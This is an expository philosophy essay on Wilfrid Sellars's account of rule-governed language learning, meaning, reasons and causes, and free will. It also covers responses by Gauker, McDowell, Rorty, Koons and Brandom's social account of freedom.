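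Sellars thinks that the rules covering a child's first words are oughts-to-be. She satisfies them because her father obeys the corresponding oughts-to-do. That stops the regress, since she needn't understand a rule to satisfy it. The account also allows for mistakes. When she calls the orange "red", she departs from the pattern her father is trying to bring about, even if the remark fits some other pattern in what she has said. The rule is more than an onlooker's description of her, because her father's thought of it partly explains why she talks as she does.

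This changed Sellars's view of perception. In 1949 he had said that the link between "red" and red things was tied behaviour and that no rule covered it, since such a rule would have been the circular one about seeing red. By 1974 he could say that a rule did cover it, because an ought-to-be can apply to a response that the speaker doesn't choose.

### A child learns "red"

The father points at the red lamp on the barrier and says "red", and he is delighted when the child says something like "wed". When she calls a green boat red, he shakes his head and says "green". O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, states the kind of rule the father has in mind: other things being equal, speakers of English ought to respond to red things with the thought or remark that they are red. This qualification allows for dusk, coloured spectacles and a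 child who is busy with something else. Sellars calls this kind of response a *language-entry transition*, a step from perceiving something to saying something. He says the child's noises at this stage count as words only "by courtesy and anticipation".

A parrot could also reach this stage. Suppose the ferryman now gives his parrot a nut only when it says "red" in front of something red. The parrot's response is then pattern-governed, and the ferryman has the pattern in mind, so a rule covers what the parrot says in much the same way as a rule covers the child's first "wed". The same is true of the dog in the 1949 example, since its trainer had an idea of what it ought to do when he snapped his fingers. If the child has something that these animals lack, it must come from something other than being trained to a pattern the trainer has in mind.

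Part of it comes from the connections between words. O'Shea quotes Brandom's observation that the parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet", or implying "That's coloured". The child learns to do all of this. Sellars calls such steps from one remark to another *intra-linguistic moves*. Many of them are omissions. The child learns not to say that the boat is red and green all over, just as older speakers don't say that it is raining and not raining. Sellars thought that these negative uniformities play a much larger part in meaningful speech than positive ones, and that we should think of the rules behind them as constraints rather than incentives.

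She also learns to act on what she says. At breakfast she says "I'll have the red cup" and reaches for the red cup. If she regularly said this and then reached for the blue one, her parents would begin to wonder whether she knew what "red" meant. The step from language into action is a *language-departure transition*. Sellars's own example is a person who says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it.

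The child learns the different kinds of transition together. Sellars says that nobody builds a language in layers, with names for things at the bottom, logical words in the middle and talk about words on top. What looks like the start of a new stage is usually several half-learned abilities beginning to work together. Once she has got the hang of how "red" works, she can really say that something is red, without knowing any rules. Sellars holds that the right uniformities of behaviour are enough to give a beginner's utterances their meaning, while her parents think about how the words ought to function.

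But she is not yet a full member of the linguistic community. Sellars says that she becomes one when she can think about words as well as things, and so can train and criticise other speakers and herself. Suppose her younger brother calls an orange "red" and she tells him that people don't say that about oranges. A week later she makes the same mistake, stops, and says "No, orange." She is now correcting herself by the standard that others used to correct her. In time she may also propose new standards, as a painter does when she insists on distinguishing scarlet from crimson, though her family never did. The parrot will never correct another parrot for saying "red" at the wrong moment. Even if it squawks when this happens, it can't say what was wrong.

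Sellars denies that an adult speaker perceives, infers and decides by obeying the rules that she merely satisfied as a child. He compares Jones and Smith. Jones says, "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith reasons that if he is entitled to say that all men are mortal, then he is entitled to say that no non-mortals are men. He judges that he is entitled to say the first, and says it. He concludes that he is entitled to say the second, and says that too. Both utter the same two sentences in the same order, but only Jones infers one from the other. Smith works out what he is allowed to say and then says it. His reasoning itself contains inferences, and if he could draw those only by consulting further entitlements, he would be back in the regress of 1954.

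The same goes for perception. A man can decide to look into the next room, but he can't decide to be convinced that there is a burglar in it. So training and correction give the speaker a second ability, to notice when pattern-governed behaviour has gone wrong, without replacing that behaviour with something more deliberate.

### What it is to say that "und" means and

Sellars pairs his account of how a child acquires meaning with an account of what people are doing when they say what a word means. He discusses the sentence "'Und' (in German) means and". It seems to report a relation between a German word and a meaning, but its last word doesn't join things as "and" normally does, and there is no obvious object for it to name.

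Sellars's solution is that the speaker holds up his own word as a sample, to tell his listener that "und" does in German the job that "and" does in English. This is like telling someone with an unfamiliar chess set that the piece called the *Dame* is the queen. The remark classifies the piece by the moves that the rules allow it, whatever the piece is made of, and doesn't link it to a further object, the Queen. On this view, to say what an expression means is to classify it by its function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* gives a parallel example, the German "rot", which we classify as a word that functions like our "red".

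This helps explain how a child who says "red" differs from a parrot that makes the same sound. For Sellars, the child is thinking aloud and the parrot is not, because of how her utterance coheres with her other utterances and with the situation. Many people would say instead that the child also does something inwardly, meaning red by the word. Sellars does believe in inner episodes of thought, but he holds that we form our idea of them on the model of speech, so we can't use them to explain what makes speech meaningful.

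Functions can also be more or less alike. Sellars remarks that bishops are more like castles than like knights. If Germans used "oder" only for "one or the other or both" and we used "or" only for "one or the other but not both", we might count the two words as the same for some purposes and as different for others. There may therefore be no single answer to whether a particular two-year-old means red by "red". Her father can reasonably say yes if he wants her to pass his red cup, but someone who wants to know whether she would accept that scarlet things are red may have to wait a few months before saying yes.

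Sellars acknowledged that the classification helps only a listener who already knows how to use the sample word. He thought that one could in principle describe a language completely by listing its rules, without any sentences about what words mean. But he thought that in practice we can hardly do without such sentences, because we would find it difficult or impossible to spell out the rules.

### The first trainers

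On this account, the child learns from parents who can already think about rules, and who learned from their own parents. If we go back far enough, we reach speakers whose parents couldn't think about rules, and it isn't clear who trained those speakers.

Sellars made his own problem harder in *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962). He held that thinking can occur only within a framework in which people can criticise and support thoughts, and he described its arrival as a jump to something irreducibly new. If so, it seems that no ancestor could have had only part of the ability and passed it on.

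The best reply is that, as with the bees, natural selection can make a pattern govern behaviour without a trainer. Early humans might have inherited or picked up patterns of calls, for example one call for leopards and another for snakes, together with a tendency to cuff youngsters who gave the wrong one. They would have called and cuffed unreflectively, with no rule in mind. Later some of them might have begun to make sounds about their sounds, and the cuffing would gradually have become criticism. This story fits Sellars's remark about abilities falling into place together better than it fits his talk of a jump.

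The reply removes the need for a first trainer who understood rules without having learned any. It has more trouble explaining what made a call wrong before anyone thought about it. If the call was wrong because the others cuffed the caller, the standard is a regularity in cuffing, and Kripke's sceptic can ask which regularity. If it was wrong because selection favoured calls that matched the right predators, the standard comes from biology, and philosophers disagree about whether biology can give a sound a meaning.

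The sceptic can raise the problem about the girl's own father and teacher, without going back to prehistory. Her father has approved only a finite number of uses of "red", and her teacher will mark only a finite number of sums. If Sellars replies that the teacher wants pupils to add and not to quadd, so that 5 would be a mistake, the sceptic will ask what makes it the case that the teacher has addition in mind. Sellars counts "knowing how to go on", in Wittgenstein's phrase, among the patterns that a learner picks up. This correctly describes what the pupil acquires, but it doesn't explain why this way of going on is the right one.

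So Sellars's middle way works for a learner who grows up among people who already have standards, but it doesn't derive standards from a world that contains none. That is a serious gap for anyone who wants to reduce norms to facts about behaviour, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this wasn't Sellars's aim. The encyclopedia describes him as treating norms as conceptually irreducible, although they rest on nothing more mysterious than people's collective practice.

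### Gauker's complaint

Gauker (2025) raises another objection in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, arguing that Sellars never makes clear what the moves and transitions are. Gauker, who wrote his doctoral thesis under Sellars in Pittsburgh, says that when he tries to write down the rules for an ordinary word, he can't find enough of them.

Gauker's example is the word "dog". We may infer from "It's a dog" that it is an animal, but the same holds for "cat", so this rule doesn't distinguish the two words. Perhaps we may infer that something is a dog if it is friendly and furry and makes yelping and growling noises, but some foxes may fit that description. On perception, Gauker asks whether there is a rule that anyone looking at a dog in sunlight may say "That is a dog", even if the dog looks like a sheep and she only glimpses it. As for action, it would be absurd to have a rule that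 someone who is in the mood to pet a dog, and says "This is a dog", must then pet it. Gauker allows that the problem doesn't affect the narrower project of explaining logical words, such as "and", by rules of inference.

O'Shea's earlier description of the rules answers part of this. They hold only other things being equal, so the sheepdog in poor view is not a counterexample. Following the philosopher Jaroslav Peregrin, he adds that the rules mostly exclude combinations of remarks and seldom require a particular one. On this reading, we should expect limits, such as not calling the same animal a dog and a cat, rather than a rule about when to say "dog". Gauker says that prohibitions that help to fix a word's meaning are also hard to find, but this one does a little to distinguish "dog" from "cat", and there are many others like it.

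Sellars also counted more inferences than Gauker's first example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he included both the step from "This is red" to "This is coloured" and the step from "It is raining" to "The street will be wet", which depends on how the world works. If steps of this kind help to fix meaning, many inferences are available for "dog". Dogs bark, they don't lay eggs, and they may bite if you tread on them. The problem is then that there are too many, because a vet and a toddler draw very different conclusions from "It's a dog", and we don't normally think that they mean different things by the word. Sellars can answer that their uses are similar enough for most purposes, since he lets the purpose of the classification decide how much similarity it requires. That answer is reasonable, but in giving it he concedes that he has no list of the rules that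 give "dog" its meaning, and that there may be no such list.

Without a list of the rules for each expression, Sellars's account remains a sketch of a theory of what each expression means. But his account of learning doesn't need the list. The father can recognise that "dog" is wrong for a sheep, and correct it, without being able to write down the rule, just as most people can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical but can't say which rule of grammar it breaks.

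Gauker also worries that a set of rules might be definite and still be useless. He imagines a language with good rules for saying "That's a dog", "That's a horse" and "That's a pig", in which the only conclusion anyone may draw from any of these sentences is "How very nice!" Its speakers sort animals correctly and gain nothing from it, so following rules doesn't by itself explain how people use language to cooperate. Gauker points out that Sellars raised this objection himself in 1954, through an imaginary pragmatist, and never answered it satisfactorily. Still, a child could make mistakes in the "How very nice!" language, and her parents could correct them, so the example doesn't show that Sellars was wrong about how trained behaviour follows a rule. It does show that his account of the trainers is incomplete, because he doesn't explain why they think children ought to show a certain pattern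 of speech and not a useless one.

Gauker also observes that nearly all of Sellars's examples are of people talking to themselves. In one that Sellars used in class, a man reaches the mailbox, slaps his forehead and says aloud to nobody that he forgot to bring the letters. Sellars began with candid thinking aloud because he wanted to avoid treating speech as a mere tool for expressing thoughts that were complete without it. He thought this view would follow if every remark were an action directed at somebody else, since perceiving and inferring aren't actions and would then have to take place in some medium other than language.

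But the choice leaves out conversations like the one at the bridge, where a neighbour may challenge what the adult says. Perhaps answering a challenge belongs among the intra-linguistic moves, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists responses to other people's talk there, along with inferences. Even so, giving grounds when asked is different from drawing a conclusion on one's own, because the neighbour's challenge changes what the adult has to do next. Sellars describes how a parent who knows the rules corrects a child who doesn't yet know them. He says much less about two adult speakers, either of whom may be wrong.

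## Sellars on reasons, causes and free will, 1956 to 1994

Before he turns the car round, the neighbour may ask the adult, "Do you know that, or are you guessing?" Sellars explained what the adult would be claiming if he said he knew in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", his 1956 London lectures. He wrote in section 36 that when we call a state one of knowing, we are placing it in the logical space of reasons, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically. A doctor could describe the adult's pulse, his feeling of confidence and the trace the notice left in his brain without saying whether he knows. To say that the adult knows is to credit him with a right to tell people that the bridge is closed, and with the ability to defend that right.

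In *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, the philosopher John McDowell reads this as a version of the traditional view that knowledge is justified true belief. He thinks Sellars went too far in denying that saying someone knows something is empirical description. The neighbour can learn from experience that the adult knows, for instance by questioning him, and there is no clear reason not to call the result a description. McDowell is right, but this doesn't undermine Sellars's main point that nobody can spell out what "he knows" means in words that leave justification out. Sellars compared the attempt to the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the alleged mistake of defining "good" by some natural fact, such as what gives pleasure.

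For Sellars, a person who knows by looking that the lamp on the barrier is red must be reliable about colours in that sort of light and be aware that she is. The parrot that says "red" in front of red things meets the first condition at most. Brandom thinks the second condition is too strict, and that it is enough if somebody else can vouch for the speaker. The space of reasons also includes beliefs that aren't knowledge. At five past twelve, the bridge has reopened, so the adult no longer knows that it is closed. But his belief that it is closed still needs grounds and still rules out other beliefs, so it belongs in the space of reasons too.

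### Two images of human beings

Six years later, in "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man", Sellars described two pictures that people have of themselves. The *manifest image* is the world as we know it from ordinary experience, including what we learn by observing carefully and generalising. In this image, we can't define what is distinctive of persons in terms of animals or mere things. The *scientific image* is the picture a unified science would give. It explains what we observe by postulating things we don't observe, such as particles. In this image, a person is a very complicated system of such things.

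Sellars thought that science is the final authority in describing and explaining the world. He held that the objects of the manifest image are appearances of systems of imperceptible particles. This makes it hard to see what is left of persons, since no inventory of particles includes duties or mistakes.

Sellars answers that calling someone a person does more than describe her. To think of a creature as a person is to think of it as bound up with oneself in a network of rights and duties, and Sellars held that we do this by sharing intentions with it. These have the form "We shall do, or not do, actions of such a kind in such circumstances". A community's most general shared intentions define what counts as correct and incorrect in it. For example, the people who live near the river intend, as a group, that any of them who knows the bridge is closed will warn the others. Because the neighbour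 belongs to this "we", he has a right to the warning and a duty to pass it on. Sellars didn't think a person had to be human, and gave a dolphin and a Martian as other possibilities.

Giladi (2022), in *Persons, Peirceish, perfidious pluralism*, notes Sellars's remark that the framework of persons needs to be "joined" to the scientific image rather than reconciled with it, though elsewhere in the same essay Sellars does speak of reconciling them. Conflicting accounts of an accident need reconciling, but a decision to take the ferry doesn't need reconciling with a map of the river, because the decision doesn't describe the river. If thinking of people as persons partly consists in sharing intentions with them, a completed science would have no competing account of what we do when we think of them that way.

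### Irreducible in one way and reducible in another

Sellars said that norms are *logically irreducible* but *causally reducible* to facts. Logical irreducibility concerns what we mean. "You shouldn't have told him the bridge was closed" loses some of its meaning if we translate it as "People round here frown on those who say that a bridge is closed when it is open", because somebody can accept the translation and still ask whether people are right to frown. Koons (2022), in *Sellars on Compatibilism and the Consequence Argument*, gives a different kind of example. It is absurd for a person to assert both that it is raining and that it isn't, but there is nothing absurd about two groups of her nerve cells firing at the same time. If we talked only about the cells, we could no longer say what was wrong with her assertions.

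The second half concerns what makes things happen. A historian explaining why the people by the river hardly ever lied about the bridge can say that their parents punished lying, that they came to believe lying was wrong, and that this belief affected what they did. She doesn't have to say that lying *is* wrong, because the wrongness isn't an additional cause alongside the belief. Sellars went further and held that, in principle, every explanation in terms of thoughts and intentions has a counterpart that doesn't mention them, although even in the simplest cases it would be too complex to use.

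Koons uses the example of a driver who needs a new fuel pump to explain why the usual explanation is worth keeping even if it has such a counterpart. Some pumps are mechanical and others electric, but the dealer needs to know that this one has to move fuel from the tank to the carburettor. A list of the movements of its particles would not tell him that it was a pump. Similarly, different states of the brain could do the job of the belief that the bridge is closed. This is a good reason to keep both kinds of explanation, but it doesn't yet show that people are free, because the same reason applies to fuel pumps, which nobody thinks are free.

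### Being caused and being compelled

Sellars turned to free will in "Fatalism and Determinism" (1966). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as five claims that can't all be true: (1) people are sometimes able to do something other than what they actually do; (2) whatever a person does is an event; (3) nothing happens without a cause; (4) causes always determine their effects; and (5) nobody whose act was causally determined was able to act differently. Some philosophers give up the fourth claim, since many now think that an event's causes can make it merely probable. Sellars took determinism to be a principle of the scientific image, and he disputed the fifth claim.

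Sellars's examples show that compulsion is only one of the ways causes can work, but many people accept the fifth claim because they think of a cause as something that forces a person to act. If professional wrestlers throw a man out of a window, leaving the room is something that happens to him, not something he does. If the adult obeys a robber's order to tell everyone that the bridge is closed, he has been compelled, but he has still acted. Sellars counts an action as under a person's voluntary control if she wouldn't have done it had she willed, just before, not to do it. By this definition, even the frightened adult speaks voluntarily. Koons points out that Sellars's argument depends mainly on what it is to be *able* to do something.

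The best-known argument for the fifth claim is the *consequence argument*, whose standard version comes from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Let P be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were human beings, L the laws of nature, and S the fact that the adult said the bridge was closed. Let N before a statement mean that it is true and that nothing anyone has ever been able to do might have made it false. Then:

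1. Necessarily, if P and L, then S. (This follows from determinism.)
2. So N(if P and L, then S), because nobody can do anything about what is necessary.
3. N(P and L), because nobody can do anything about the laws of nature or the distant past.
4. So N(S).

The last step relies on the rule that if N(p) and N(if p, then q), then N(q). If the argument is sound, the adult was never able to keep quiet.

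Sellars had not seen such a formal version in 1966, but he had a reply to the thought behind it. He defined ability roughly as follows: a person is able to do something just when no circumstance makes it impossible. A man cannot warn his neighbour if he has laryngitis, or if the neighbour has already driven off. But if the whole earlier state of the universe counts as a circumstance, it follows immediately that nobody can ever do anything except what they actually do. Sellars calls that earlier state a "pseudo-circumstance". Nobody deciding what to do, or assessing what someone else did, counts it among the circumstances of the action.

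In his "Reply to Alan Donagan" (1975), Sellars adds that a thing doesn't lose a capacity just because it isn't using it. A car travelling at a hundred miles an hour can still go at ten, even if earlier events made its present speed inevitable. It would lose that capacity if the driver wrecked the gearbox. Similarly, an explosion may leave a person unable to deliberate for a while, and the sight of heroin may make an addict unable to will to leave it alone. Unlike these causes, the causes of the adult's remark, such as the notice and the car keys, didn't take away an ability.

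The appeal to abilities also helps with Danielle, who was incapable of wanting the blond puppy. Sellars can say that she, like the addict, is unfree here because she lacks the ability to will otherwise. Being able to will something different at random would not make either of them free. They need to be able to will in line with their reasons. Danielle may know that the blond puppy would suit her better, but that doesn't affect what she can want. The adult is better off because he could change his mind if his neighbour reported having just driven across the bridge.

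Koons defends a bolder reply to the consequence argument: he argues that determinism is false of actions. A person's beliefs and desires don't determine exactly which state her brain is in, so they don't determine what she will do next either. He also says that we can't draw conclusions about what a person was able to do from a description of the past in terms of particles, because words like "able" and "inevitable" have a meaning only within one framework or the other. In a 2019 paper the philosopher Christian List defended a similar view, apparently without knowing Sellars's.

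This reply is less convincing, because conclusions often cross from one vocabulary to another. If a geologist calculates that the hillside will slide at noon, the farmer below can conclude that he will lose his barn, although "barn" isn't a term in geology. Koons answers that actions are a special case, since explaining something as an action already means explaining it by the agent's reasons. But even if he is right, this doesn't establish freedom. A description of a lottery machine that mentions only the drum and the number of balls also leaves open which ball will come out, but that doesn't make the machine any freer. The point about the car is more useful, because we learn something about abilities from it.

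Critics think Sellars's approach leaves out what matters. *Against compatibilism* (2004) argues that if determinism is true, conditions outside our control ultimately compel everything we do. Sellars had answered this in his 1970 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, where he wrote that the past is "not something with respect to which we are passive". He was rejecting the idea that whatever has a cause must have been pushed into its state by something else, as the wrestlers push the man. The adult's own reading and thinking are part of the past that led to his remark, and it would be odd to say that they pushed him, so "compel" is the wrong word. But the critic can drop the word and still use the argument about ultimate sources, since Sellars doesn't show that the chain of causes began with the adult. *Straight freedom* (1982) calls the reply to Donagan the definitive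 defence of compatibilism but doesn't accept that compatibilism solves the problem.

### A thinking mechanism

The 1970 address takes its title from Kant's phrase "this I or he or it (the thing) which thinks". In it, Sellars asked whether something could think and still lack the freedom that Kant cared about. As O'Shea explains, Sellars imagined a mind that forms concepts and draws conclusions, but only in response to challenges from outside and only according to its settled dispositions. He called it a thinking mechanism and compared it to a computer. It has what Sellars called "relative spontaneity" because it searches for relevant information, but something else always sets it going.

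Such a mind could also make choices, using its desires and information about the world to work out what it might do and then choosing the course that appealed to it most. Suppose the neighbour asks the ferryman whether the bridge is open, and it is. The ferryman could reason, "Let me do what makes me happiest. I'd like the fare, so let me say it's closed." A thinking mechanism could reason this way with great cunning. Or he could reason, "Let any of us do what promotes our common good. So let me tell him it's open, even though it costs me the fare." For Sellars the second line of thought differs in kind because it starts from a principle for everybody rather than from one of the ferryman's own wants. People are free in the fuller sense because they can act on such a principle for its own sake. They can also refuse to, so the ferryman is free even when he lies.

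This account doesn't require the ferryman to escape from causes, but it leaves the boundary of the thinking mechanism unclear. An engineer might give a machine the principle about the common good as its starting point. Sellars could reply that the machine would merely conform to the principle, like the dog that sits up when its trainer snaps his fingers, whereas the ferryman affirms it when he could have affirmed the other. He would then have to say what affirming a principle involves beyond being disposed to act on it. O'Shea notes an apparent circle here, because Sellars explains what we ought to do by the intentions we share, but thinks that a state counts as an intention only because of its place among norms. O'Shea regards the circle as harmless because people inherit norms and revise them as they go. That is a fair description of the ferryman, but it doesn't tell us what to look for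 in a machine.

### If the causes are enough, what is left for the reason to do?

A neuroscientist might trace the whole process that led to the adult's warning, from the light from the notice to the movements of his tongue, and find no gaps. We had thought that he spoke because his neighbour was about to drive to a closed bridge. But if the activity of his nerve cells was sufficient for the words, this reason seems to have played no part in producing them. It might still justify what he said without explaining why he said it.

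Many philosophers of the 1950s, under Wittgenstein's influence, would have replied that reasons are not causes. They thought we give a person's reason to make sense of her action, not to say what produced it. Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that this can't be right, because a person may have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The adult wanted both to save his neighbour a wasted journey and to have company for the afternoon. Each wish makes sense of the remark. If he spoke only for the company, something must make this true, and Davidson's answer is that the wish for company caused him to speak and the other wish didn't. Sellars agreed that explaining an action by reasons is a special case of explaining it by causes.

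This does not yet answer the neuroscientist, since there now appear to be two sufficient causes for one remark. Davidson addressed this problem in "Mental Events" (1970) by arguing that a particular thought is the same event as something in the brain, and that we can describe it as a thought or as a brain event. Sellars too held that each particular mental state is a brain state. On this view, the neuroscientist has found the adult's reason, his concern for his neighbour, under a different description, rather than a second cause of the remark.

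Some philosophers still doubt that the reason causes anything *as* a reason. If a loose sign with the words "Bridge closed" drops on a man's foot, it hurts him because it is heavy, and the words are irrelevant. Perhaps the adult's thought moves his tongue by its electrical properties, and it is equally irrelevant that the thought is about his neighbour. We can test this by asking what would have happened if things had been different. A sign with other words and the same weight would have hurt just as much. But if the adult had believed that the bridge was open, he would have said something else. And if a slightly different pattern of cells had carried his belief that it was closed, he would probably have given the same warning. What he says depends on what he believes, and such dependence is our usual evidence that one thing causes another.

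So the reason does have an effect, if "reason" means the adult's taking something to count in favour of speaking. This causes him to speak whether or not the thing really does count in favour. Once the bridge has reopened, his belief is out of date, but that can affect what he says only later and indirectly, for example when the neighbour returns from the far bank to complain and the adult learns to check the date on notices.

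### McDowell, Rorty and O'Shea on a complete causal account

Philosophers often divide Sellars's followers into a left wing, which includes Richard Rorty, Brandom and McDowell, and a right wing, which gives priority to his faith in science. The left wing starts from his argument that sensations can't justify a belief unless the person already has concepts. But Rorty and McDowell draw different conclusions about causes and freedom.

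In *Mind and World* (1994), McDowell contrasted the space of reasons with the *realm of law*, where we understand an event by showing that it follows from the laws of nature. He agreed with Sellars that the space of reasons can't be reduced to the realm of law, but thought Sellars had made trouble for himself by identifying nature with what science describes. As Valencia (2025) explains in *Reason, Nature, and the Image of Man-in-the-World*, McDowell's alternative is that human beings acquire a *second nature* through their upbringing, which he calls *Bildung*. A child brought up in a language comes to see some things as reasons for others. Physics doesn't describe this, but it isn't supernatural, because it is an ordinary part of how human animals mature. McDowell later admitted that he had wrongly suggested there were only two ways of understanding things. A biologist's explanation of a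 hawk's eye, for example, doesn't give the hawk's reasons, but it may also differ from the way physicists explain an orbit.

McDowell's account of freedom begins with animals. A hare that runs from a fox is responding to danger, and running makes sense, so he is willing to say that it has a reason to run. But the hare can't consider the danger *as* a reason. A person who sees water coming over the road feels inclined to turn back. Because she can say to herself how things are, she can step back from that inclination and ask whether the water is deep enough to justify it. If she then turns back, her action is up to her and no longer just the outcome of forces in her nature.

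For McDowell, a complete account of a speaker in terms of natural laws would not show that she was unfree, because whether she is free is a different question. A determinist will ask whether her stepping back was also inevitable. If it was, McDowell has to say that it can still be up to her, and Sellars's remarks about abilities would help him explain why. But McDowell is reluctant to offer a theory of this kind himself, because he thinks the conflict between reason and nature comes from a mistaken picture of nature and will disappear when we give that picture up. Valencia ends by describing the two sides as deadlocked over whether philosophers owe us an explanation here at all. Someone worried about determinism will be disappointed to hear that the worry rests on a mistake but not how something inevitable can be up to us.

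In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Rorty took from Sellars the idea that justification is a matter of what people let one another say. He thought that we talk about molecules when we want to predict and control things, and about reasons when we want to hold a conversation, and that neither vocabulary gets closer to what a person really is. He could therefore accept that we might in principle predict every movement of a person's body, including her larynx. But he added that someone who could predict all the noises people will make in the year 4000 still wouldn't be able to join in their conversation.

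Rorty held that a complete causal account couldn't show that a speaker was unfree, because freedom isn't a hidden fact about her that science might disprove. He thought the danger to freedom was practical, and that torturers and brainwashers already had the means to take it away. But this view makes it hard to say when somebody *ought* to use the vocabulary of reasons. If the river people decided that managing the neighbour was more convenient than arguing with him, they would be treating him as a mechanism. We want to say that they would be wrong about him, because he can give and understand reasons. Rorty can say that he would hate to live among such people, but he can't appeal to what the neighbour really is.

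O'Shea can, because he keeps both halves of Sellars's formula, which says that we need the language of norms to describe a speaker's abilities, but that those abilities exist entirely in the material world. Sellars held that a person who accepts a principle shows it in regularities in what she does. If the adult accepts that he should say the bridge is closed only when it is, he mostly follows that principle, and his training and nervous system explain why. On this view, a complete causal account would explain how the adult manages to be answerable to norms, and we couldn't infer from its completeness that he isn't free.

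Whether we would ask the adult for his grounds depends on which causes the neuroscientist finds. Suppose she found that a tumour was making him say "The bridge is closed", and that he would have said it whatever was written on the notice and whatever his neighbour told him. We would stop asking him for his grounds and take him to a hospital. Suppose instead she found that his words depended on what he had read, and that he would have taken them back if he had heard that the bridge was open. She would then have found some of the causes that make it worth asking him for his grounds.

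## Brandom: freedom as being treated as one of us, 1979 to 1994

Rorty could not say that the river people would be wrong about the neighbour if they managed him instead of arguing with him. In 1979 Brandom, who acknowledged a debt to Rorty's book, started from a similar thought and concluded, more boldly, that the neighbour is free because other people treat him as one of themselves. On his view, there is no further fact about the neighbour's freedom for them to get wrong.

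### From greetings to freedom

The argument starts from what makes a performance correct. Suppose the members of a community greet one another with gestures. An arm movement is a correct greeting among them exactly when the others treat it as one, for example by returning it. They needn't say anything about it or have a rule in mind, and nobody could prove them all wrong by examining the movement. Brandom calls such things *social*. He contrasts them with *objective* things, such as the galaxies more than a hundred light-years from the Earth, whose nature doesn't depend on how any community treats them. An utterance has both objective features, such as its loudness, and social ones, such as whether it is appropriate.

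A social practice would be very hard to describe in purely objective terms. Communities, like courts, decide new cases by looking to earlier ones, so the verdict on a performance may depend on when it comes up. It may also depend on who considers it first, since most English speakers leave it to experts to say what counts as molybdenum. And the response that makes a performance correct may itself have to be correct. Suppose the river people show that a warning was in order by thanking the speaker. A sarcastic "thank you" doesn't count, so we also need to know what makes thanks correct, and that depends on a further response. Brandom thinks such chains need never end in a response that an outsider could identify by its physical features. The outsider might then have to predict everything that anyone in the community would ever do, whereas the members only need to agree well enough about what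 is appropriate.

Suppose a stranger walks up from the river and says "Die Brücke ist gesperrt". People who know no German can deal with him in two ways. They can look for a causal explanation of the noise, and perhaps find that he makes it only when the bridge is closed. They could then use him as they use the water gauge. Or they can *translate* the noise, taking him to be doing what they do when they say "The bridge is closed". To translate him, they rely on their own practices without explaining them, and note where his differ. Although they can explain his noises one at a time, they have to translate them together, because one noise means "closed" only if he has others for "open", "since when" and so on. Once they have translated him, they expect him to have grounds for his warning and to take it back if the bridge turns out to be open.

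When members of a community translate a stranger, they take him into their community. Brandom holds that a community has the final say over who its members are. What it says about them can be false, as when a family calls its lodger one of the family but never lets him eat at the table, but how its members act settles the matter. So no objective fact about the stranger makes translation the right way to deal with him. This view also offers an alternative to both naturalism and non-naturalism about norms, which assume that any difference between norms and facts is objective. Brandom replies that the difference is real but social, because it is a difference between two ways of treating the same behaviour.

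Brandom's last step uses Kant's idea that to be free is to answer to norms. If a speaker answers to norms only because others treat him as a member, then he is free only because they treat him as one. "He is free insofar as he is one of us," Brandom writes, and he concludes that "man is not objectively free". He doesn't mean that freedom is imaginary, since the stranger can't become free just by thinking that he is, any more than he can become a citizen that way.

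### Prediction, trees and record-changers

Brandom accepts that someone with enough information about the adult's physiology, training and recent surroundings might have predicted his remark, at least statistically. His neighbour can still translate him, since predicting and translating him don't exclude each other. Brandom doesn't need Sellars's argument about the ability to act otherwise, because he doesn't make freedom depend on that ability. An incompatibilist will object that Brandom has changed the subject, since the fact that other people count the adult as one of them doesn't settle whether he could have kept quiet. That question remains, but Brandom thinks answering it wouldn't tell us what distinguishes the adult from a decaying atom.

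Brandom himself raises a different worry. People can look for a causal explanation of anything, but they can also translate anything. They can take a branch's groaning to express exhaustion, or consult a rock as an oracle. They can take a record-changer, a device on old gramophones that puts on the next record when one finishes, to be telling them that the record is over. If freedom depends only on how others treat a thing, a tree could apparently be free too.

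Brandom answers that some translations involve much more strain than others. A tree can take part in very few of our practices, and only badly, so it can be only a second-class member. Suppose the river people translate a certain creak as "The bridge is closed" and then ask the tree since when. If the wind has dropped, they have to count its silence as an answer. If it creaks again while cars are crossing, they have to call the creak a joke or a lie. They soon have to supply all the good sense in the conversation themselves. The record-changer does better, because its one remark usually comes at the right moment, but nobody can ask it whether it is sure. Brandom mentions infants, cats and temperamental cars as borderline cases. Treating a remark as merely caused also involves strain when people can't say what caused it.

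It is hardly up to the river people whether the creaks fit a sensible translation, so this strain may seem to bring back an objective difference. Brandom says that such differences are only differences in convenience. A community can consider what it takes to be the facts about a candidate, but what matters is how it finally treats the candidate. Money is similar. Salt dissolves in the rain, which is a good reason not to use it as money, but it is money wherever people accept it in payment. The position is at least consistent, but freedom may not be much like money, because refusing to treat a candidate as free might wrong the candidate, while refusing to accept salt does not wrong the salt.

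### New sentences and new intentions

Brandom found the account unattractive as it stood for another reason, which he took from G. W. F. Hegel's criticism of Kant. If being free just means being subject to norms, it doesn't matter which norms they are. A man who said only "Good morning" and "Pass the salt", at the right moments, might be as free as a poet. Hegel thought there was a higher kind of freedom, the artist's, which requires belonging to a community but also requires more than that.

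To describe this kind, Brandom uses Chomsky's observation that most sentences in ordinary conversation are new, without inferring that they have no causes. He is interested in the community's ability to judge a sentence nobody has used before, which its members can't have learned to use through approval of earlier uses. A learner has mastered the language only when she can produce new sentences that others find appropriate and can understand theirs, which she shows by drawing conclusions from them that others accept.

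This ability lets her do more than describe things. Brandom points out that a dog, or a child who can't yet speak, can't want to prove a certain theorem, believe that the international monetary system needs reform, or intend to surpass Blake as a poet. The child lacks these thoughts as well as the words for them. The two-year-old at the barrier can want the red cup, but she can't intend to get the bridge reopened in time for the harvest fair without first learning how people talk about dates, repairs and permission. Brandom calls the positive freedom to say, believe and intend new things *expressive freedom*, and she can gain it only by submitting to the norms of a language.

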